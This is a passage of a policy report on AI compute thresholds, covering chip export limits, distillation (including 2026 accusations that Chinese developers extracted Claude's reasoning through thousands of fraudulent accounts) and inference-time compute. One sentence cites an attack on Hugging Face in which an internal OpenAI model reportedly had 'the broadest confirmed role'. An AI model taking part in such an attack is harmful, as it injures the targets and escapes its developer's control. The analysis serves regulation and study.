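The US government took longer to deal with memory. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The restriction made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but did not apply to memory already inside a permitted chip such as the H20.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia lost the market even though the H20 still met every published limit. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump said that the government would take 15 percent of the sales.

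In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added memory bandwidth to its published limits while loosening them. It dropped the presumption of refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and began to consider each application separately. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,832, more than six times the H20's.

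Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for the MI325X, within 1 percent of the new limit. AMD launched the chip in 2024, before officials set the limit just above it, so its narrow margin has a different cause from the H20's. Officials did something similar with a 25 percent tariff, which JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes as applying to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, a band that contains the H200. A product just below a limit is therefore evidence of avoidance only if the limit came first. Legislators could create the same false appearance of avoidance by setting a compute threshold just above the models they wanted to exempt.

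Sellers of the H200 had to accept several other conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and buyers had to pass compliance checks. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips' performance, so the government no longer relied entirely on the manufacturer's specifications.

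Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was itself restricting imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and the first deliveries it allowed came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason. An interim chief executive announced the halt, and Jensen Huang has since returned to the job, so it may not last. Because Beijing was holding back so many chips, we can learn little from the sales figures about how well the American limits work.

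A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 measures whole data centres instead of single chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of TPP. The Bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so splitting chips between buildings doesn't avoid the requirement.

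According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), 12 million units correspond to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 16 bits and 50 percent utilisation, a data centre of that size would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations. The total doesn't count memory, so renting 750 H200s uses as much of the allowance as renting 750 H100s but provides 43 percent more memory bandwidth. The rule therefore still leaves companies that want to run models the gap that Nvidia used in the H20.

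### From chips to training runs

The chip case shows that a company with enough at stake will design a product to within a percent or two of a legal limit, and will do it again when the limit moves. The H20's TPP was accurate but had become a poor guide to how well the chip could generate text. A model's training compute could likewise be reported accurately and become a poor guide to its capability.

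Nvidia could lose most of its Chinese data-centre sales by crossing the chip limit, though, whereas a developer that crosses a compute threshold mainly takes on safety duties. Nvidia could also make a weaker chip for China and go on selling the full H100 elsewhere. A developer that trains one main model for every market would make it weaker everywhere by stopping at the European threshold. It could instead offer Europeans a smaller model and keep the larger one for other customers, but it would then lose sales of its best product in a large market. The chip case is therefore a poor guide to how many developers will avoid the thresholds now. It would become a better one if California adopted the shutdown powers proposed in November.

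Chip limits are also easier to get around in one respect, because they restrict the speed of each chip and not total computation. A buyer with enough money and electricity can use 6.7 H20s in place of one H100, or run the chips for longer. Neither helps a developer stay under a compute threshold such as 10^25 operations, which counts the total however many chips perform them.

But avoidance would be much harder to see with training compute. Nvidia sets a chip's specification when it designs the chip and publishes it for buyers, who would complain if the chip ran slower than advertised. Anybody could check the A800 against the limit, and the Bureau closed that loophole within about a year. A training total is private, and a margin as narrow as the H20's 1.3 percent would be too small to detect given the 30 percent error that European rules allow.

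## Does distillation hide the compute behind a model's abilities?

Distillation can hide most of the compute behind a model's abilities, even when its developer reports training compute honestly. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student's total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, even if the student would be far weaker without it.

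Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. It also accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. By the end of 2026, such accusations had become a dispute between governments.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, a student model is trained on the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next token, whereas ordinary pretraining uses only the token that came next. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and only three words could follow. The teacher might give "mat" 70 percent, "sofa" 25 percent and "moon" 5 percent. Raw text would give the student only one of these words, probably "mat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "sofa" is a reasonable alternative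 and "moon" a poor one.

A model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. A developer can first divide the scores by a number called the temperature, written τ:

p(token) = exp(score / τ) / (sum of exp(score / τ) over all tokens)

The student's loss at each position in the text is then

loss = −τ² × (sum of p × log q over all tokens)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, both at temperature τ. A temperature of 1 gives the models' normal probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns teacher probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent into about 54, 32 and 14 percent, so the student learns more about the unlikely tokens. A higher temperature also shrinks the adjustments to the student's parameters, and the factor τ² makes up for that. If the student's probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent, its loss at a temperature of 1 is 0.87. Matching the teacher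 exactly would bring the loss down to its minimum of 0.75.

In a simpler version, the student trains with the ordinary loss on text that the teacher wrote. A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so this works with any model that answers questions over the internet. If the teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers, the student can learn the reasoning too.

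Distillation saves compute by reducing the number of tokens the student needs. The student still performs about six operations per parameter for each token, and the teacher adds about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model learning from raw text would have to see about a hundred similar sentences to estimate the 70 percent for "mat" to within 5 points, whereas the teacher supplies the number directly. Reasoning text saves even more compute, because a teacher trained with reinforcement learning has already made the many failed attempts that the student can skip.

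### What the experiments measured

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how good a student will be in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study done mostly at Apple. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. Some experiments used the same teacher for students of many sizes, and others gave the same student a range of teachers. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. One formula fitted the results to within about 1 percent:

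student loss = teacher loss + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. M depends on the teacher's loss and on how that compares with the loss the student would have reached without the teacher. The other letters are fitted constants.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one used ten times as much compute because its recipe was worse. A better teacher helps only up to a point. When the teacher was too far ahead of the students, its probabilities were harder to imitate and the students ended up worse.

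Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's training is part of the bill. The total for teacher and student is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats training on raw text up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond it, training on raw text does at least as well. If the developer has to train a teacher for the sake of one student, Busbridge and colleagues found that spending the whole budget on raw text always gives a better model.

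They also estimated how a developer should divide its compute when it has to train the teacher, run it and train the student. With 10^25 operations and a student of more than 10 billion parameters, the three shares should be about equal. For a student under 3 billion parameters, most of the compute should go to running the teacher and training the student. These are long extrapolations, because a run with the largest model and the most data in the study would have taken about 4 × 10^22 operations.

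The study measured only average loss. The best-known evidence on problem-solving came from DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

DeepSeek also compared two models with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. The model distilled from R1 solved 72.6 percent of the problems, while the one trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47 percent. R1 itself solved about 80 percent.

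A few weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published the s1 experiment, which used far less data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, that is about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the European threshold. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 before the training, 15 afterwards, and 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer.

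The teacher in a project like s1 often belongs to another company. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. A public total of that model's training compute would not include o1's training or, in practice, the operations o1 used to write the answers.

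### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model lets a developer match a given model with up to about ten times less compute. Besides distillation, the estimate covers kickstarting and reincarnation, two reinforcement learning methods that use a trained agent to train a new one faster. They base the estimate on results that measure quite different things.

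| Example | Saving | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times | Compute of the student and of ChatGPT |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times | Size of the student and the teacher |
| DistilBERT | 40 percent | Size of the student and the teacher |
| MiniMA | 50 times | Compute of the student and of its teacher |
| Distilled language models in one 2023 study | 60 percent | Compute for the same performance |
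| Kickstarted agent | 9.6 times | Training steps for the same performance |
| Reincarnated agents | 10 to 15 times | Compute to match the earlier agent |

Only the last three rows hold performance constant, and only one of those is about language models. A 60 percent saving is a 2.5-fold reduction in compute. The size comparisons show how small a student can be, but not how much compute an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to train the teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as the student's compute budget grows, so no single factor is likely to suit every model.

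### What students fail to learn

Early experiments with this kind of imitation were disappointing. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. The new models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But they gained little of its knowledge, and targeted tests showed little or no improvement except on tasks well represented in the training examples.

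Before the successes of 2025, teacher models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning, so students could copy the steps as well as the answers. Base models had also become larger and better. A model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned a lot of mathematics, and a thousand worked examples may mostly teach it to use what it has learned.

The later tests were also narrower. Thirty competition problems don't show whether a student has its teacher's broad knowledge, and a thousand mathematics examples can't teach a model facts it has never seen. So the 2023 finding probably still holds for general knowledge, which comes mainly from pretraining.

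Events in China also suggest that distillation can't replace pretraining. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, is behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model. An unnamed source said that new American limits on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Another said that the gap between major releases at Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. American companies and agencies have accused both developers of distilling on a large scale. If distillation could replace pretraining, losing computing power would hurt them much less.

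Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that stopping distillation would affect the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on computing power would affect the large pretraining runs.

Distillation also depends on someone else continuing to make better teacher models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

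### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers had moved from copying reasoning text to longer processes that also generate, clean and grade data.

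Anthropic published more detail eleven days later, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported campaigns, some of them much larger, by seven Chinese developers. The table combines EconoTimes' description of those reports in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) with Lawfare's description of a letter from Anthropic to lawmakers.

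| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Before late February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Before late February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Before late February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
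| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The figures can't be added up because they cover different, partly overlapping periods. They also don't prove that distillation grew quickly, since Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records. It said it linked accounts to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it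 had already completed. These requests look much more like a way to get training data than ordinary use.

OpenAI later said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot has since told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Critics in the West have pointed out that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Kimi model to generate early training data.

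The US government took Anthropic's side. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the State Department asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable described by TechRadar. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

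So far, the US government has mostly threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that it could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. By mid-October it had put no company on that list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". The Straits Times reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

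### How much did distillation contribute?

Outsiders can't check whether the companies trained on the answers they collected, or how much doing so improved their models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering, data and model design, but neither they nor the official gave figures.

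The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation helped a model. If a typical exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16 million in Anthropic's February report would total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, far too little to replace pretraining. But s1 improved a model with only 1,000 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped a lot with particular skills.

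Better evidence may come from Anthropic's countermeasures. The company said in October that early results showed distillers could collect 90 to 99 percent less data, according to EconoTimes. If distillation was the main source of Chinese progress, releases that rely on further training of an existing model should improve more slowly from late 2026. But the data-centre rule that took effect in November could also affect progress, and developers may still hold data they collected earlier. Some also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware.

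### Whose compute does the law count?

The European Commission generally counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a 300-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens, then distils a 30-billion-parameter student using the teacher's probabilities on 5 trillion tokens.

| Part | Operations |
|---|---|
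| Training the student | 9 × 10^23 |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 3 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 2.7 × 10^25 |

The Commission's general rule seems to include the first two rows, which total 3.9 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the teacher's training would raise the total to 3.1 × 10^25.

If the student learns from answers written by another company's model, its developer can't know how many operations produced them, but those operations add little to the total. If the teacher used a hypothetical 500 billion parameters for each token, writing 32 billion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3 percent of the threshold. Only a rule that counted the compute used to train the teacher would change whether a student crossed the threshold.

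New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations the distilled model itself had used. The amended law seems to omit this clause. Even with the clause, the $5 million minimum would have exempted small projects such as s1, whose final training run cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

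Pistillo and Villalobos suggested two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 operations in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The first would cover even a student made for $14, unless the law also set a minimum cost. The second depends on their tenfold estimate, which may be much too high for language models. They thought enforcement would be manageable, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024. But they also noted that distillation is cheap enough for that number to grow quickly, and that a team of six had built Orca.

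They were also concerned that a company could train a very large teacher model, keep it in-house, and release only a student below the threshold. In California, training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, so it would avoid only the transparency report that comes with releasing a frontier model.

European law is less clear, because its duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider placing the model on the EU market. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the AI Act, these duties don't apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A company might argue that making training data is internal work, but a regulator could answer that the teacher is essential to the product because the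 student wouldn't exist without it.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. She begins with the attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model used only for internal research had, according to the company, "the broadest confirmed role". An unreleased teacher could cause harm in the same way, so checking only the student would miss the more dangerous model.

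### Do teacher and student together follow the curve?

A distilled model's own training compute is a poor guide to its abilities. The 32-billion-parameter student of R1 did much better than a similar model that DeepSeek trained directly, mostly because of work that R1 had already done. An outsider comparing the two would see a large gain that the student's own training compute couldn't explain.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's solves part of the problem. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student can't reach a lower loss than a model of the same size trained on raw text with the combined compute. Distillation lets developers reuse the teacher's compute, but the combined total still limits how good a student of a given size should be, at least in average loss.

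Adding a teacher's compute to its student's can greatly overstate the student's ability. DeepSeek's smallest student of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved about 29 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 percent for the version with 32 billion. R1 taught both, and its compute makes up most of the smaller student's combined total. This method also counts the same teacher again for every student, and one teacher may have dozens. A regulator could better predict a student's ability from the teacher's test results and the student's size, which are close to what the scaling formula uses.

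Anthropic argues that unauthorised distillation has misled observers about export controls. They see Chinese developers progress quickly with few chips and conclude that chips matter less than they thought, but Anthropic says much of that progress came from American models that took a great deal of compute to train. The logic is sound, and the experiments with R1 show that the effect is real. But Anthropic competes with these developers and supports export controls, and its evidence doesn't show how much of the progress distillation explains.

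### Three reasons to distil

Companies would distil models even without any law, because small models cost less to run. The Chinese government encourages distillation for the same reason. The Straits Times reports that a national policy package published in January supports it as a way to bring AI into factories. Distillation to cut running costs is part of efficiency drift, and it would make the student model's training compute a worse guide to its capability even in a country with no compute thresholds.

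A shortage of chips gives developers another reason to distill. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can get a difficult answer from an American model with one expensive query and then train on it many times. To the extent that export controls cause the shortage, distillation is a strategic response to a rule, though the rule limits chips, not total training compute. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the controls still have some effect.

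There is no documented case of a developer distilling a model to stay under a compute threshold. The companies that American agencies accused of copying American models had strong commercial reasons to do so regardless of the European threshold. A developer with its own unreleased teacher is more likely to distill to avoid the threshold, but it would be hard to identify from outside. Companies normally sell a cheap student alongside the expensive teacher, since some customers will pay for the better model. Selling the teacher elsewhere while offering Europeans only the student would be suspicious. A company that sold the teacher nowhere might have held it back for safety reasons, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

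## Does computation at the time of use escape the thresholds?

Training totals leave out inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Inference compute mattered little to regulators when each answer used a small and fairly fixed amount. But since late 2024, developers have sold models that can use a thousand times more computation on a hard question than on an easy one, and that give better answers as a result.

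### How a finished model gets better answers

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers. A short reply might take 1,000 tokens and a long chain of reasoning 100,000, and the extra tokens let the model work in steps and correct its mistakes. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose with the computation it used on each question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reproduces the chart in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

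A model can also attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 100 attempts include a right answer 63 percent of the time, and 500 attempts do so more than 99 percent of the time. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof line by line with very little computation. A business plan is much harder to check, so extra attempts at one help much less. Extra attempts also don't help when the model lacks an idea that the problem needs, because every attempt will fail.

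Developers also run copies of a model as a group of agents. One copy might split a job into 20 parts, and 20 others might each use 50,000 tokens on one part. Those 20 copies would use a million tokens in total, a thousand times as many as a short reply.

Computation at the time of use can improve performance greatly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go, ran its network thousands of times before each move to look ahead. According to Ord, it reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 by looking ahead, and the same network reached 3,055 without it, roughly the level of a human professional.

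### Where the count stops

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question, but the developer then adjusts the model's parameters according to the results, so the computation counts as training under SB 53 and apparently under the European Commission's rules too. The parameters don't change when the model answers a customer. An identical chain of reasoning can therefore count toward the thresholds if a developer trains on it but not if a customer only reads it.

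A developer therefore can't get under a threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in the October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. He estimates that the reinforcement learning took roughly 10^26 operations, which would reach the American threshold even without the pretraining.

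### The exchange rates

Pistillo and Villalobos report that a developer can usually reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request. In mathematics and coding, using 10^5 to 10^6 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 10^3 to 10^4. In other fields, gains usually level off after the first thousandfold increase in inference compute.

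Their figures come from an earlier study for Epoch AI, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which gave three rates for different kinds of task.

| Task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
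| Tasks where checking is cheap and many attempts can run in parallel | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^3 to 10^4 times |

Pistillo and Villalobos call the middle rate usual, but the earlier study limited it to reasoning tasks. For most language tasks, it found a saving of only about tenfold. The study saw the last rate only in coding problems and formal mathematics, where a computer checks the answer. It could not give a figure for chains of reasoning, which have since become the main way of using more inference compute. It based its estimates partly on other techniques, such as repeated sampling and looking ahead in the board game Hex.

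### A model held under 10^26

Suppose a developer wants the abilities of a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, but trains one with 10^24 and makes up the difference with more computation when the model answers. Assume both models have about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommended. At six training operations per parameter per token, C = 120 × P², where C is training compute and P is the number of parameters. The small model therefore has about 91 billion parameters and the large one about 910 billion. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter. The table uses Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 operations.

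| Model | Operations for a 1,000-token answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, used normally | 1.8 × 10^14 | $0.00013 |
| Small, with 100 times the computation | 1.8 × 10^16 | $0.013 |
| Small, with 1,000 times the computation | 1.8 × 10^17 | $0.13 |
| Large, used normally | 1.8 × 10^15 | $0.0013 |

Real costs would be higher because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but the ratios between the rows are more reliable.

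The small model saves about $69 million in training, but each answer costs about 1 to 13 cents more than the large model's. The extra cost cancels the saving after about 6 billion answers at the better exchange rate, or 550 million at the worse one. A service that gave 500 million answers a day would lose the saving within two weeks even at the better rate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the cost per answer might deter developers from using this method to stay under a threshold.

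But the developer could use the extra computation only for hard questions. If one question in a thousand gets it, a thousand answers cost 14 to 26 cents on the small model and $1.28 on the large one. The other 999 answers would be worse than the large model's, though many customers might not notice. Someone who needed only a thousand excellent answers, perhaps to plan an attack, could get them for $130 or less without anyone having trained a model above the threshold.

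In coding, the same calculation extends to models much further below the threshold. At the most favourable rate, a model trained with 10^22 operations would need a million times its normal computation per answer to match one trained with 10^26. That comes to about $13 an answer, which is little to pay for a working attack on valuable software. At the end of 2024, hundreds of models were above 10^23 operations, and even more were above 10^22. But a model trained with only 10^22 operations would probably never produce the right program, however many times it tried.

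The cost of an answer also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that developers pay for inference with every use but points out that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly. By one estimate, the cost of running a widely used set of tests falls by a median of 73-fold a year, though the figure varies a lot with the method. Part of the fall comes from better models, so the small model's $13 answer wouldn't necessarily cost 18 cents a year later.

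### Ord's argument

Ord's argument depends on where the extra inference happens. If developers use it mainly at deployment, when customers ask questions, abilities can grow while training totals stay still. He offers a rule of thumb for this case:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute (four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), it gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It would then perform like a model trained with about 10^27 operations, well above the American threshold, even though its actual training compute is far below it.

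If developers instead use the extra inference during training, the computation counts toward the thresholds. They might have a model reason at length to produce good training data, or they might copy AlphaGo Zero's method. That program looked ahead to find better moves than its network would have chosen, trained the network to choose those moves directly, and repeated the cycle many times. The network became strong even without looking ahead. Ord thinks language models might improve quickly this way, but as of October 2025 he knew of no company that had made it work. The danger for regulators is that a company could keep such a model secret, since the European duties begin only when the company places the model on the market.

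In the early version of his essay, Ord wrote that inference at deployment "threatens to break" the whole approach of compute thresholds. In the October version, he wrote that it "complicates" them. One reason he gives for keeping thresholds is that large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute. This is a good defence of a law meant to identify the leading models, but a weaker defence of one meant to identify every model able to help with, say, a biological weapon, because extra inference lets models below the threshold reach that level.

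Models that use more computation per answer are harder to use at scale. If each answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. That limits harms that need millions of copies, such as mass fraud, but not harms that need only a few very good answers.

### Have the plateaus moved?

Ord's other reason for keeping thresholds is that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau, after which more computation doesn't improve performance. He thought researchers were quickly pushing these plateaus back, and pointed to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation either could use before reaching a plateau.

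Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international halt to AI development that would rely on compute thresholds. He grouped the results by the number of tokens each model used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year period, using more tokens brought smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none.

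On most of the tests he examined, however, the plateaus tended to move to higher token counts over time, as the best scores came to use more tokens. The one clear exception was a test of reasoning over long texts. Scores at a given number of tokens also rose over time, which is what efficiency drift would produce.

Ruiloba Portilla then compared models with different training totals. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He calls this gap 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is within the earlier study's range for a tenfold saving in training compute, and 1.4 would match Ord's rule of thumb almost exactly. But the comparison covers only one tenfold step on one test. Ord's example needs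 three such steps in a row, and the plateaus make the later ones less likely to work.

Two OpenAI models released on the same day give a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model scored higher however many tokens the two used. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in tokens. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more. So on hard problems, the kind that matter for dangerous abilities, inference compute seems to add to the advantage of training compute instead of replacing it.

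These results don't cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them, the method behind the largest exchange rates. They come mostly from science and mathematics tests. The training totals of closed models are estimates, and scores can depend on how the tester sets up the test.

Companies are running many more agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

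### What the laws leave out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110, and the emerging British code of practice for frontier AI. All three use training compute to trigger obligations, and none attaches an obligation to inference. The September review doesn't cover the American state laws, but those also define a frontier developer by the compute it uses for training.

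EU rules partly cover computation at the time of use. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires developers to take inference compute into account. A developer above the threshold therefore has to consider what its model can do with a lot of computation per answer. Developers below the threshold have to do so only if the Commission designates their model under the Act based on its capabilities, a power California doesn't have.

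The wording of the EU AI Act also fits groups of agents poorly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that the Act's systemic-risk rules apply to "models", while a growing share of the risk may come from systems built out of them.

Ansari also catalogued 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and judged that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. For example, AI companies count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, because they bill for them. But the company that runs the model also controls the count, so the count is reliable only if the company is honest. He rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and most don't cover people who run open models on their own machines.

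### Did the laws cause the shift?

The order of events allows for a strategic response.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Villalobos and Atkinson publish their exchange rates |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 sets a threshold of 10^26 |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
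| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump revokes the order |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

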